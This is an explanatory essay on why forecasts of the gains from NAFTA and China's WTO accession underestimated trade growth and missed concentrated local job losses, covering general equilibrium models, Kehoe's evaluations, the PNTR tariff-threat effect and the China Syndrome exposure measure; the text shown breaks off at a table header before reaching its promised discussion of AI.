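# How forecasts of widely shared gains from trade went wrong, and what this means for forecasts about AI

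## What the experts forecast for NAFTA and for China's entry to the WTO

Between 1993 and 2001 the United States took two large steps towards freer trade with poorer countries. It joined Canada and Mexico in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force from January 1994 until a successor replaced it in July 2020. It also backed China's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body that sets most of the rules for international trade. Before both decisions, most American economists forecast small benefits for nearly everyone, serious losses for a few, and a clear gain for the country as a whole. They also expected trade to make China freer. Economists now make similar forecasts about artificial intelligence, and enough time has passed to check the ones about trade.

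### What changed in law

NAFTA was to phase out virtually all barriers to trade and investment among the US, Canada and Mexico, according to *Policy-Makers Can Ease Transition to Free Trade* (Los Angeles Times, October 1992). The three countries' leaders signed the agreement that December. The House of Representatives approved it by 234 to 200 on 17 November 1993, the Senate approved it by 61 to 38 three days later, and President Bill Clinton signed the implementing act on 8 December. Mexico had to lower its barriers much more than the US, whose tariffs (taxes on imports) were already small, according to *Estimating the Effects of NAFTA* (Arnold 1993), a review of 19 studies for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which does economic analysis for Congress.

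The China decision is easier to misread, because it consisted of two separate acts and neither of them lowered an American tariff.

One was a change in US law to give China permanent normal trade relations (PNTR). Chinese goods already entered the country at the low tariffs that applied to almost every other trading partner, but this access had to be renewed every year. PNTR ended what the Associated Press, in *House Approves China Trade Bill* (2000), described as two decades of "turbulent annual reviews". The House passed the bill on 24 May 2000 by 237 to 197. Democrats, President Clinton's own party, voted 138 to 73 against it and Republicans 164 to 57 for it, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Vote Results for Roll Call 228* (2000). The Senate passed it in September by 83 to 15, and Clinton signed it in October, as CBS News reported in *Clinton Inks China Trade Bill*.

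China joined the WTO in December 2001. A country that joins makes concessions to the existing members, and China's were large. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Gene Sperling, Director of the National Economic Council* (2000), Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers said that China's average tariff would fall from 25 percent to 9 percent, and its car tariffs from between 80 and 100 percent to about 25 percent. The US was already a member and had almost nothing to concede. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999) identified one exception, which was that the US would have to extend to China the phase-out of its import quotas on textiles and clothing. Rosen (1999), in *China and the World Trade Organization*, added that the US would also have to take its trade disputes with China to the WTO instead of settling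 them directly with Beijing.

China would probably have joined the WTO whether or not Congress approved PNTR, but Summers argued that without it, European and Japanese firms would get the benefits of China's concessions and American firms would miss out. Since all the tariff cuts were on the Chinese side, it was natural to discuss the deal as an opening of China's market to American exports, and Summers and the economists who supported him mostly did.

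### Small gains for everyone, large losses for a few

Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, endorsed China's entry at that same briefing, on 25 April 2000. He said that every opening of trade "hurts some small number of people, and hurts them appreciably". The gains, he said, are spread over everybody, so each person gets only a little, but the total is very large. Economists call such benefits diffuse gains, as when a shirt costs two dollars less, and such harms concentrated losses, as when a shirt factory closes.

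Solow told reporters that some jobs and capital would move to China. He expected China to compete for some low-wage American jobs while its market created better-paid, more skilled ones, and he called this "a bargain for us". Asked to weigh the gains against the losses, he said it was "not even close".

He also had an explanation for the trade unions' opposition. Workers who fear for their jobs make a lot of noise, he argued, while the 90 percent or so of union members who might gain an hour of work or a slightly better wage from exports keep quiet because they will never be able to trace the gain to trade. This is a fair point about politics, but it also makes the forecast hard to check. Such gains are nearly invisible in the data, so researchers have to infer them from a model, whereas anyone can count the layoffs at a closed plant.

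The judgment "not even close" relies on a standard test. Economists needed a way to call a change good for a country when it harms some of its people, since a rule that allowed no losers would block almost every reform. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. This is called potential compensation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement makes 280 million people better off by $100 a year each and costs 200,000 workers $50,000 a year each. The gains come to $28 billion a year and the losses to $10 billion. The agreement passes because each winner could give up about $36 to cover the losses in full and still keep about $64.

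The policy passes the test whether or not anyone hands over the $36, because compensation only has to be possible. That is what "potential" means here, and a listener can easily miss it. If nobody pays, the 200,000 workers are as badly off as they would be under a policy that failed the test. The test also gives a dollar that a comfortable household saves at the till the same weight as a dollar that a laid-off machinist loses in wages.

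Arnold reached this kind of conclusion about NAFTA. He expected winners and losers in both the US and Mexico, with the winners' total gain exceeding the losers' total loss. For three of the studies, he could divide the yearly gain in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) by the number of jobs that would have to shift from shrinking industries to growing ones. The lowest of the three results was $35,000 a year per job, so the gains looked more than large enough to compensate the losers. But no estimate of GDP could show whether Congress would compensate them.

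### How wide the agreement was

In early September 1993, about 300 economists signed an open letter urging Congress to pass NAFTA. The Deseret News editorial *Leading U.S. Economists Agree NAFTA Is Beneficial* (1993) expressed surprise that conservatives and liberals from the major universities and think tanks agreed, and summarized their view as a prediction that NAFTA would create more American jobs than it destroyed. On the day of the House vote, The Harvard Crimson's *A Resounding Yes* (1993) quoted John Leahy, an assistant professor of economics, as saying he did not know of anyone who was against it. The political scientist Robert Keohane said, "Anyone who's taken any economics and understood it is in favor of NAFTA."

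However, the effects they agreed on were fairly modest. *Taking Note*, a sceptical November 1993 column in the magazine of the research group NACLA, drew on a front-page New York Times article to report that the economists expected a slight effect on the number of US jobs, "neither a windfall nor a disaster". *Why trade?* (Dahl 1993), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, quoted the CBO's finding that the net effect on the US economy would be "positive and very small". The effect could hardly have been large, because Mexico's economy was only about 4 percent of the size of the American one.

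Politicians made higher forecasts than economists. In a speech on 14 September 1993, Clinton (1993) said he believed that NAFTA would create 200,000 American jobs in its first two years and a million in its first five. It would be unfair to attribute the million to economists, so anyone who judges "the experts" on NAFTA first has to decide whose forecast they are judging.

The White House itself produced the letter on China released at the April 2000 briefing. Martin Baily, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), said the council had contacted economists outside the administration to draw it up. He and his colleague Robert Lawrence signed at the top. *U.S. Economists Sign Letter Supporting China's WTO Entry* (2000), the State Department's copy, lists 149 names, including 13 Nobel laureates and 10 former chairs of the CEA. Milton Friedman, the century's best-known free-market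 economist, signed, as did James Tobin, Paul Samuelson and Joseph Stiglitz, who disagreed with him about a great deal. Summers called it a once-in-a-generation event for people like Friedman and Samuelson to take the same side on a major public question.

Their economic claims were general. They said China's entry would raise living standards in China and in its trading partners, create opportunities for American businesses, farmers and workers, and improve the allocation of resources around the world. They also made claims about freedom, saying that reform had already given Chinese citizens more choice about how they work and live, that new communications technology would help them exchange ideas, and that a commitment to WTO rules could "advance the rule of law in China".

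The letter contains no figures and no mention of losers, although Solow told reporters that a small number of people would be hurt appreciably. The signatories also did not mention PNTR, the measure before Congress; Baily said that the council could not legally address pending legislation. When a reporter pressed him, Solow guessed that 80 or 90 percent of the signatories would favour PNTR as well. He was probably right, but they signed a letter supporting only China's membership of the WTO.

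### Numbers, words and assumptions

These forecasts are too different to collect in one list and mark true or false. Some are numbers, some are predictions in words, and some of the most important were never stated.

A forecast that gives a number looks like the easiest kind to judge, provided we know exactly what the number counts. Clinton's forecast of a million jobs counted only jobs created, and he conceded that NAFTA would eliminate others. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that opposed the agreement, said the most widely quoted study on the other side was by Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, and interpreted it as forecasting a net gain of about 170,000 jobs after five years. Because Clinton's figure doesn't subtract job losses and the study's figure does, either could be right while the other is wrong.

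The bigger difficulty is that most of the economists' numbers are estimates of a policy's effect, which nobody can observe directly. The U.S. International Trade Commission estimated that China's tariff cuts would leave US imports from China almost 7 percent higher. It compared the actual economy of 1998 with a simulated one in which the cuts were already in place, so it was not forecasting how much imports would grow. Suppose that imports would have doubled over the next decade without the agreement, from $100 billion to $200 billion. If the 7 percent estimate is exactly right, they reach $214 billion with it. It would be wrong to conclude from this 114 percent rise that the commission was off by a factor of sixteen, because 100 percentage points of the rise would have happened without the agreement.

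Arnold complained that some observers made this mistake about the free trade agreement between Canada and the US. Both economies fell into recession shortly after the two countries began to phase in the agreement, and these observers decided that the models predicting benefits for Canada had failed. Arnold replied that most economists blamed the recession on other causes and believed that things would have been worse without the agreement.

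Outcomes might have been worse without the policy, but forecasters can say that after any bad outcome. By the same logic, supporters can't credit a trade agreement with a boom that might have happened anyway. Scoring such a forecast requires an independent estimate of what would have happened without the policy, for instance from industries or towns that the new imports hardly touched. Total import growth still matters for planning. A senator who heard "7 percent" and expected few extra goods was poorly prepared for the next decade, even if that estimate of the policy's effect was exactly right.

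Verbal predictions have the opposite problem. They describe the world as people would experience it, which makes them more useful, but their wording is often too vague to test. "Some small number" of people could mean many different numbers. Arnold wrote that workers and owners of capital in shrinking industries would suffer "temporarily", without saying how long. Two years would fit the word, but fifteen hardly would. The economists who signed the 2000 letter were also careful in places. They wrote that China's entry *will* raise living standards but that WTO rules *can* help advance the rule of law, and a claim that something "can" help is very hard to refute. The fair way to judge such predictions is to decide, before looking at the outcome, what an ordinary listener would have taken the words to mean at the time. Solow's statement can be tested reasonably well this way, since he predicted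 three things: few losers, appreciable harm to each, and a total gain far larger than the total loss.

The studies also left important assumptions untested. Solow did not mention where the losers lived or how long they would take to recover. Arnold said at the outset that his review would not cover the effects on individual states or regions, except where they bore on the general results. The eight chapters of the U.S. International Trade Commission's full report of September 1999 cover subjects from Chinese import licences to courier services and American textile employment, but none is about American regions or how displaced workers would find new work. To conclude from these studies that the losses would be manageable, a reader had to assume that people who lost their jobs would find others reasonably soon, wherever they lived.

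Nobody stated such an assumption, so it can't be marked wrong as a number can. It is more useful to ask whether the conclusion depended on it and whether the experts had the means to examine it. An omission is not in itself a fault. Arnold was open about his limits, and the commission answered the questions that the government's trade negotiators had put to it. In hindsight, people can also see omissions that never happened. ITIF's *Why Did the US Pass China PNTR?*, a hostile retrospective from a Washington think tank, reports that senators barely discussed the possibility that American firms would move production to China and ship the goods home. That may be a fair description of the Senate, but Solow had raised the movement of jobs and capital himself and judged it small compared with the gains.

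The main forecasts sort as follows.

| Kind of claim | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | NAFTA raises US GDP by between nothing and about 0.3 percent | Most studies in Arnold's review, 1993 |
| Stated number | NAFTA creates a million US jobs in five years | Clinton, 1993 |
| Stated number | NAFTA adds about 170,000 US jobs, net, after five years | Hufbauer and Schott, as read by the Economic Policy Institute, 1993 |
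| Stated number | China's tariff cuts raise US imports from China by about 7 percent and US exports to China by about 10 percent | U.S. International Trade Commission, 1999 |
| Verbal prediction | Workers in shrinking industries suffer temporarily | Arnold, 1993 |
| Verbal prediction | A few people lose appreciably, everyone gains a little, and the total gain is far larger | Solow, in the White House briefing, 2000 |
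| Verbal prediction | Living standards rise in China and its trading partners; WTO rules can help advance the rule of law in China | *U.S. Economists Sign Letter Supporting China's WTO Entry*, 2000 |
| Untested assumption | Displaced workers find new jobs reasonably soon | Needed to call the losses manageable |
| Untested assumption | Losses do not pile up in particular places | Needed to judge the result from national totals alone |

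## How the trade models worked and why trade outgrew them

The assumption that displaced workers soon find new jobs was built into general equilibrium models, the computer models of a whole economy from which economists took most of their numbers. Prices in these models adjust until every market clears, meaning that buyers want exactly as much of each good as sellers offer, and employers want exactly as many workers as there are. Job loss in such a model is brief and costs nothing. The models also forecast far too little trade, which became clear only after the agreements took effect.

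### From a tariff cut to a gain in welfare

The U.S. International Trade Commission described its 1999 model of China's accession in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

The model begins with data for one year. The staff divided the world into 14 regions, where the US and China each counted as one region, and divided each economy into 40 sectors, from paddy rice to electronic equipment. They entered what each region produced, consumed and sold to every other region. Most of the figures came from an academic database for 1995, which they updated to 1998.

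The update was rough because the trade between each pair of countries was partly a projection. The commission's percentages imply that the US was selling China about $7.9 billion of motor vehicles and parts a year. *American Access to China's Market* (Hufbauer and Rosen, 2000), a brief written for Congress at a Washington think tank that favoured the deal, lists American vehicle exports to China of $213 million in 1999.

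Next, the staff cut China's tariffs to the levels China had offered in April 1999 and left other policies alone. Foreign goods became cheaper inside China, and Chinese buyers switched towards them. How far they switch in a model like this depends on a rule that economists call the Armington assumption. It treats the same product from two countries as two different products that can partly replace each other, so that American and Chinese soybean oil compete without being identical. In its simplest form the rule is:

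imports ÷ home goods = k × (price of home goods ÷ price of imports)^σ

The exponent σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between home goods and imports. Suppose σ is 4 and a country abolishes a 10 percent tariff, so an import that cost $110 now costs $100. The price ratio rises by a factor of 1.1, and 1.1 to the fourth power is about 1.46, so buyers buy about 46 percent more imports per unit of home goods. The constant k comes from the base-year data. If a country imported none of a good that year, k is zero, and the model gives zero imports of it however far the tariff falls.

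Chinese oil mills then lose sales to imports, their revenue falls below their costs, and they shrink. The workers they lay off move to expanding industries, such as clothing and toys, and China exports more. That changes prices, wages and output in the US and everywhere else, and the computer searches for a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market again.

The last step is to subtract the original numbers from the new ones. The change in welfare is roughly how much more households can consume, in dollars.

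There is a shortcut that gives a feel for the size of such gains. When a country removes a tariff of its own, and world prices stay put:

gain ≈ ½ × tariff × change in imports

With a 10 percent tariff, a buyer pays $110 for something that costs the country $100. Once the tariff is gone, the first extra import goes to someone who values it at almost $110, so the country gains nearly $10. The last extra import goes to someone who values it at barely more than $100, so the gain is almost nothing. The average gain is $5 per $100 of extra imports, or half the tariff. If imports rise by $10 billion, the gain is 0.5 × 0.10 × $10 billion, or $0.5 billion.

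Under this formula, the gain is small compared with the trade that produces it. Up to $10 billion of sales may move from home firms to foreign ones for the country to gain $0.5 billion. The gain is also proportional to the change in imports, so a forecaster who predicts a fifth of the actual change will also predict a fifth of the gain.

### What the assumptions ruled out

A model of this kind cannot forecast unemployment. It assumes that the size of the workforce is fixed and that wages adjust until everyone has a job, so total employment cannot change. It was therefore a mistake to read such a study as evidence that trade would not put people out of work.

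The commission stated openly that its model also lets workers move "relatively easily and without cost" between industries, and that its results therefore illustrate possible long-term adjustments and not the short-run impact. It did not say how long the long term was. Hufbauer and Rosen, who built their own estimates on the commission's, gave a figure of about three years for the changes in trade, but nobody gave one for how long workers would take to adjust.

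The model did not divide the US into states, towns or families. The US Trade Representative, the official who negotiates trade agreements, had asked the commission how China's accession would affect the distribution of household income. The commission replied that its model could not distinguish richer households from poorer ones. Instead, it estimated that the average wages of skilled and less skilled workers would each change by less than 0.05 percent.

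The assumption about products attracted less attention at the time. Because the models were built on base-year trade, a country in them could sell more of what it already sold but could hardly start selling something new.

### What the models forecast

Kehoe and Kehoe's *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* compared the results of four modelling teams. The teams predicted that Mexico, the smallest of the three economies, would gain between 2 and 5 percent of GDP, the US about 0.1 percent, and Canada nothing noticeable. The shortcut formula helps explain the small US figure. US tariffs were already low, and if the tariff is 4 percent, $10 billion of extra imports brings a gain of only $0.2 billion.

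For China, the commission ran its simulation twice. In the first run, which counted only the benefit of moving existing workers and machines to better uses, US GDP rose by $0.3 billion. The second run added investment and productivity growth in China, where lower tariffs made advanced machinery cheaper, and US GDP rose by $1.7 billion. Both figures are below 0.05 percent of GDP. American households gained $3.3 billion in the second run, or about $12 a person. The shortcut formula does not apply to the US here because the US cut no tariffs. Part of the gain came from better terms of trade, meaning that the prices of American exports rose relative to the prices of imports. Shoes and leather goods became 0.9 percent cheaper and clothing 0.2 percent cheaper.

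The losses were just as small. Output fell by 1.9 percent in footwear and leather, by 1.2 percent in clothing, and by 1.0 percent in a group of other manufactures that includes toys and sporting goods. Cotton growers gained 2.4 percent. A member of Congress who read these results would have had no reason to worry about furniture or electronics, because the model showed wood products unchanged and electronic equipment down by 0.1 percent.

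The simulation left out much of the agreement. The commission lacked the data to model the removal of China's import licences, quotas and other non-tariff barriers, or the opening of its banks, insurers and telephone companies to foreigners, so it described these in words. In a separate experiment, it removed the non-tariff barriers on 25 products along with half of China's tariffs, and the small estimated US gains roughly doubled. It concluded that its main figures understated the benefits. It also reasoned that ending Chinese rules that forced foreign factories in China to export might reduce US imports, since the firms could sell to Chinese customers instead.

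The commission ran a separate simulation, year by year from 2000 to 2010, for textiles and clothing, where the US did have to change its policy. The phase-out of import quotas was due to finish on 1 January 2005. The commission estimated that including China in the phase-out would raise American welfare by about $2.4 billion in 2006. It also estimated that China's share of US clothing imports would rise by about 18 percentage points, to over 30 percent by 2010, mostly at the expense of other exporting countries. The commission again lacked the data to estimate the effects on American jobs or output in the industry. But it wrote that clothing producers and their workers would suffer more than textile producers, and that the harm would come mostly after 2004.

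This was probably the best forecast in the study. It was too low, since China's share of US clothing imports reached nearly 40 percent in 2010, but it had the right order of magnitude and the right date. The model did reasonably well when the commission put a real change in American policy into it.

Two other published estimates agreed with the commission's because they relied on its model. *The Case for Permanent Normal Trade Relations with China*, a statement from the business-led Committee for Economic Development, put the rise in imports from China at $3 billion to $4 billion and said the new imports would mainly displace imports from other countries. It cites the commission's study for the import figure. Hufbauer and Rosen put the rise at $4.7 billion, against $5.4 billion of extra American exports. They got their import figure mostly by applying the commission's 7 percent to the $64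 billion of goods that, on their corrected count, the US bought from China in 1999.

The argument about displacement had some independent support. Hufbauer and Rosen calculated how much China would have sold to the US in 1997 if it had kept its earlier share of the market. Actual imports were $10.1 billion higher, of which they attributed $7.6 billion to sales taken from other countries and $2.5 billion to sales taken from American producers. This fits the 1990s, when shoe and toy makers were moving from Taiwan and South Korea to China, and Americans were buying much the same goods from a different country. The argument applied less well to industries in which the US still made a lot of its own goods.

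### Timothy Kehoe tests the NAFTA models

Timothy Kehoe of the University of Minnesota, who had helped summarize the NAFTA models and had worked on one himself, later compared three of the most prominent with what happened. One was by Drusilla Brown, Alan Deardorff and Robert Stern, another by David Cox and Richard Harris, and the third by Horacio Sobarzo. In *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, Kehoe (2003) concluded that the models "drastically underestimated" NAFTA's effect on North American trade and failed to predict much of the difference between industries.

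Kehoe later extended the comparison to 2009 in *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, concentrating on Sobarzo's model and Mexico's imports from the US and Canada. For each of 21 industries, he compared the growth in these imports between 1989 and 2009 with the growth the model had forecast. He measured the actual growth relative to Mexico's GDP so that ordinary economic growth would not count as a success for trade policy.

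The forecasts were far too low. Across 21 industries, the median growth forecast from Sobarzo's model was about 4 percent, while the actual median was 95 percent. The highest forecast for any industry was 21 percent. The model predicted that imports would fall in nine industries, but they rose in eight of them.

The ranking of industries is a fairer test than the totals, because many things besides NAFTA affected Mexico's trade over those 20 years, including a collapse of the peso at the end of 1994. If such events raise or lower imports in all industries, a good model should still predict which industries grow most. Kehoe measured this with a correlation, weighted so that large industries count for more. A value of 1 means that forecasts and outcomes line up perfectly, and 0 means that the forecasts are no guide. Sobarzo's model scored −0.12. Kehoe said that the correlations for the models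 presented at the trade commission's 1992 conference on NAFTA "average about zero".

So the models were no better than chance at predicting which Mexican industries, such as steel or chemicals, would face new competition. This matters more for policy than the error in the totals, because a government that wants to prepare workers who will lose out has to know which industries they work in.

Later evidence also suggests that NAFTA itself, and not just the general growth of the period, increased trade by a lot. *Estimates of the Trade and Welfare Effects of NAFTA* (Caliendo and Parro, 2015) used a newer model to isolate the effect of the agreement's tariff cuts. It estimated that the cuts raised trade within the bloc by 118 percent for Mexico, 41 percent for the US and 11 percent for Canada. These estimates also come from a simulation, but one run after the cuts had taken effect.

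### The goods nobody was trading

Kehoe's explanation concerns the constant k. In the old models, a country's existing exports reflect what it is good at, so the goods traded most before an agreement account for most of the growth in trade after it. Kehoe and his colleague Kim Ruhl found a different pattern in the data.

They sorted the goods that one country sold to another from least to most traded and divided them into ten groups of equal trade value. Of the 1,855 products that Canada exported to Mexico, the 1,326 least traded made up a tenth of the trade, and the six most traded made up another tenth. After a trade agreement, trade jumps most in the group of least traded products, and the jump always involves hundreds of them. Kehoe called this "a shocking fact".

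Fixed costs are one likely reason. Before a firm can export anything, it has to find a distributor, meet foreign standards and print new labels. This may not be worthwhile at a 15 percent tariff but may become worthwhile if the tariff falls to zero. The firm's exports would then rise from zero, which a percentage increase can't capture because any percentage of zero is still zero.

Kehoe, Ruhl and Jack Rossbach turned the pattern into a forecasting method that includes no prices, tariffs or market clearing. They calculated the share of each industry's trade that came from these least traded products before the agreement, and forecast more growth where the share was higher. Some of the results for Mexico's imports from the US and Canada are below.

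| Industry | Sobarzo's model | Method based on least traded products | Actual growth, 1989–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | −2.7% | 115.9% | 218.5% |
| Food | −5.0% | 94.7% | 128.8% |
| Nonelectrical machinery | 20.7% | 76.9% | 115.8% |
| Metal products | 9.5% | 90.9% | 94.8% |
| Iron and steel | 17.7% | 115.7% | 92.0% |
| Leather | −0.4% | 245.5% | 60.0% |
| Wood | 11.7% | 65.6% | 2.9% |
| Petroleum | −6.8% | 68.1% | −71.2% |

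The simple method did badly on leather, wood and petroleum, while Sobarzo's model at least got the direction right for petroleum. Over all 21 industries, however, the simple method's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the outcome. For the six pairings of exporter and importer among the three countries, the correlations ranged from 0.19 for Mexico's exports to the US to 0.55 for Canada's exports to Mexico. Kehoe described the result as "not great but it is better than zero".

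This finding explains the ranking of industries better than it explains the totals. Kehoe and Ruhl calculated that the least traded goods accounted for only 10 percent of the growth in trade among the NAFTA countries, and 26 percent of the growth in US trade with Chile, China and South Korea. Most of the growth therefore came from goods that the models did include, and for those goods the models underestimated how strongly buyers and sellers would respond. The elasticities may be part of the reason. Ruhl has argued that trade responds much more to a lasting tariff cut than to short-run price changes, because firms will pay the fixed costs of exporting only if they expect the lower price to last. If so, a modeller who estimates σ from year-to-year price movements will forecast too little trade.

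By 2014, trade economists had developed two new families of models, one associated with Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum and the other with Marc Melitz, which describe differences in productivity between individual producers. Kehoe argued that year that, in their current form, these models behaved much like the old ones and were unlikely to be more helpful. But in *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA: Now We Can Do It Better!* (2012), Serge Shikher had reported that an Eaton–Kortum model set up with data from before NAFTA forecast the changes that followed more accurately than the earlier models had.

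Both could be right, since a model can improve on a very poor record and still be mediocre. But Shikher's model and Kehoe's simple method both came after NAFTA's results were known. Even an honest researcher who uses only data from before NAFTA has some idea of the correct answer when choosing a method. A proper test needs forecasts that researchers publish first and check later. Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl published industry forecasts of this kind for the 2012 trade agreement between the US and South Korea.

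### What else drove imports from China

US imports of goods from China rose from $82 billion in 1999 to $399 billion in 2011, according to the Census Bureau. Accounting for new goods and for elasticities that were set too low might raise the 7 percent increase in the commission's simulation to 15 or 20 percent, but imports grew nearly fivefold, mainly because of causes the simulation left out.

One of them was PNTR, which left tariffs unchanged but removed the threat that they would rise. If the yearly renewal of China's normal trade status had ever failed, Chinese goods would have faced the rates of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, high enough to keep most of them out. The threat had some basis. Both houses of Congress voted in 1992 to end that status, and it survived because they could not override President George H. W. Bush's veto.

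For example, a firm may be deciding whether to build a toy factory in Guangdong to supply American shops. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year of losing normal tariff rates, the chance of losing them within ten years is about 40 percent. A factory that would be profitable at today's tariff may not be worth building given that risk. Once the threat is gone, the firm builds the factory, and exports rise even though tariffs haven't changed.

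Justin Pierce and Peter Schott (2016) measured this effect in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*. For each industry, they calculated the gap between the tariff Chinese goods paid and the Smoot-Hawley tariff they would have paid if renewal had failed. The gap averaged about 33 percentage points in 1999 and varied widely between industries. Most of the variation came from tariffs Congress set in 1930, too early for Chinese competition to have influenced them, so comparing industries is close to a natural experiment. If the threat of higher tariffs had mattered, removing it should have had more effect in industries where the gap was large.

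After PNTR, imports from China grew faster in products with larger tariff gaps, and more Chinese firms began exporting them to the US. Employment also fell further in industries with larger gaps. An industry with a gap of 40 points lost about 8 percent more of its jobs than one with a gap of 23 points. Pierce and Schott found no such pattern in the European Union, which had given China permanent low tariffs in 1980 and so had no threat of higher tariffs to remove. This makes it less likely that the US pattern arose simply because China was improving fastest in these industries.

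Their method compares industries with each other, so it misses anything that raised imports equally in all of them and cannot show how much of the total import growth came from PNTR. In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão (2017) used a model of firms' decisions to estimate the total effect. They attributed over a third of the growth in China's exports to the US between 2000 and 2005 to the end of the tariff threat. Their estimate depends on how likely exporters thought a tariff increase was, which nobody can observe, so it is best taken as a sign that the effect was large.

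Hufbauer and Rosen, who supported PNTR, warned in the legal part of their brief that the annual review "throws doubt on China's long-term access to the US market". In the economic part, they wrote that imports from China would grow by about the same amount with or without PNTR, because American trade barriers were not changing. They were right about the existing barriers, but they gave no weight to the possibility that a review would lead to new ones.

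The end of the textile quotas also contributed to the rise in US imports from China, but it explains little of the total. Textiles and clothing made up $7.1 billion of those imports in 1999, according to Hufbauer and Rosen's list. Even if they had grown fivefold by 2011 and the end of the quotas had caused the whole increase, that would be only $28 billion, or about 9 percent of the rise in all US imports from China over those years.

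The tariff model also had no mechanism that would make the US borrow more from abroad. In the commission's simulation, the US deficit with China grew by $586 million, but better balances with other countries more than offset this, so the overall US deficit shrank slightly. The actual US current account deficit, which measures how much more a country spends abroad than it earns there, widened to about 6 percent of GDP by 2006. A country can run such a deficit only if foreigners lend to it or buy its assets, and China was among the largest lenders. This borrowing allowed American imports to grow faster than exports, so there were fewer new export jobs to absorb displaced workers than the model implied.

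The largest cause was probably change within China's own economy, which had grown by more than 11 percent a year from 1990 to 1997. The commission remarked that no other economy so large was known to have grown so fast for so long. The government had let private and foreign firms expand, workers were leaving farms for factories, and companies from Japan, Taiwan and South Korea were moving whole industries or the final stages of assembly to the Chinese coast. The commission described these changes and wrote that they would keep altering China's trade whether or not China joined the WTO, but its estimate covered only the tariff cuts.

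Simply extending the existing trend would have given Congress a better forecast of imports from China than the trade models did. Those imports grew about 18 percent a year before China joined the WTO, from $26 billion in 1992 to $82 billion in 1999. At that rate, they would have reached $307 billion in 2007, close to the actual figure of $321 billion.

Accession still made a difference. Exports that grow by 18 percent a year normally slow down as they get larger, and the end of the tariff threat may be one reason why China's did not. Some of the earlier growth was also connected to accession, since China had been cutting its tariffs through the 1990s while it negotiated to join. But the surge was well under way when Congress voted, and a vote against PNTR would have slowed it but not stopped it.

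## How the losses fell on particular places

A forecast can be right for a whole country and badly wrong for some of the towns in it. In a country of 100 towns with equal employment, new imports might raise employment by 0.2 percent in 95 towns and cut it by 4 percent in the other five. National employment would fall by 0.01 percent. An economist who had forecast no change would be almost exactly right about the country but would have missed the 4 percent loss in those five towns.

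Economists had a reason not to worry much about local losses. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) recall in *Places versus people* that trade models of the time let workers move between regions as well as industries, so a shock to one town would soon spread thinly over many. In these models, if furniture workers in a North Carolina town lose their jobs and move to Atlanta, the town's loss turns into slightly lower pay for less-skilled workers everywhere.

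Neither Arnold nor the trade commission had broken the results down by place. A rough breakdown would have been easy to make by combining the commission's industry forecasts with the federal government's County Business Patterns, which showed how many people each industry employed in each county.

However, a map based on those forecasts would have shown only small local losses. If jobs had fallen in proportion to the commission's output forecasts, a town with 30 percent of its jobs in shoe factories would have lost about six of every thousand jobs, and a furniture town would have lost none. To predict the damage, forecasters needed a better estimate of imports as well as a map.

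### Measuring a town's exposure

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, drew the map afterwards, using the imports that actually arrived. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work. For each zone they calculated its import exposure. For each industry, take:

share of local jobs in the industry × (rise in US imports from China in that industry ÷ US workers in that industry)

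The zone's exposure is the sum of these products over all 397 manufacturing industries, in dollars per local worker. This assigns imports to zones only on paper, since Chinese sofas are sold all over the country, not just in the towns that make sofas. The formula assumes that a zone with twice the share of its jobs in an industry is hit twice as hard by that industry's imports.

Suppose that furniture imports from China rise by $10 billion over a decade and that 500,000 Americans make furniture. The increase is $20,000 per furniture worker. Suppose also that two towns each have 40,000 working-age adults. Furniture accounts for 30 percent of jobs in one town and 2 percent in the other, and neither town competes with China in anything else.

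- Furniture town: 0.30 × $20,000 = $6,000 of exposure per worker
- Other town: 0.02 × $20,000 = $400 of exposure per worker

Autor and colleagues estimated that each $1,000 of exposure over a decade lowers the share of working-age adults with a manufacturing job by 0.596 percentage points. That implies a drop of 3.6 points, or about 1,430 jobs, in the furniture town and 0.24 points, or about 95 jobs, in the other town.

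The import figures are invented, and $6,000 is high. From 2000 to 2007, exposure rose at a ten-year rate of $2,110 in the median zone and $3,110 in a zone at the 75th percentile. The calculation also assumes that the sixth $1,000 does as much damage as the first. Because the estimate comes from comparing zones with each other, the most reliable result is the gap of about 3.3 points between the two towns. The comparison would miss any effect of trade with China that raised or lowered employment equally in every zone.

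A place's exposure depended more on what it made than on how much manufacturing it had. Manufacturing's share of local employment explains less than a quarter of the variation in exposure. Among the largest zones, San Jose, the centre of Silicon Valley, and Providence, Rhode Island, were the most exposed, while Washington, New Orleans and Orlando were the least.

### What happened in the exposed places

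Comparing imports with jobs directly would be misleading. When Americans buy a lot of houses, they also buy a lot of sofas, so furniture imports and American furniture jobs rise together. Data from those years alone would make imports look harmless.

Autor and colleagues used a technique called instrumental variables to isolate the part of import growth that came from China getting better at making things. They looked at what China sold over the same years to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If Chinese sofa makers become more productive, their sales rise in Germany and Australia too, which wouldn't happen if Americans simply wanted more sofas. They used the growth in those eight countries to predict each zone's exposure, with local employment shares from ten years earlier so that factories already shrinking in anticipation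 of Chinese competition would not distort the prediction. Then they measured how jobs changed with the predicted part of exposure.

The direct comparison gives a loss of 0.17 points of manufacturing employment per $1,000, and the correction raises this to 0.60. The paper attributes about a quarter of the difference to errors in measuring local employment and the rest to demand.

The study covers 1990 to 2007 and adjusts for each zone's initial manufacturing share, education, immigrant population, women's employment and share of routine jobs that computers might replace. The table gives its main estimates, with the same arithmetic applied to the two imaginary towns.

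| Outcome over a decade | Per $1,000 of exposure | Furniture town | Other town |
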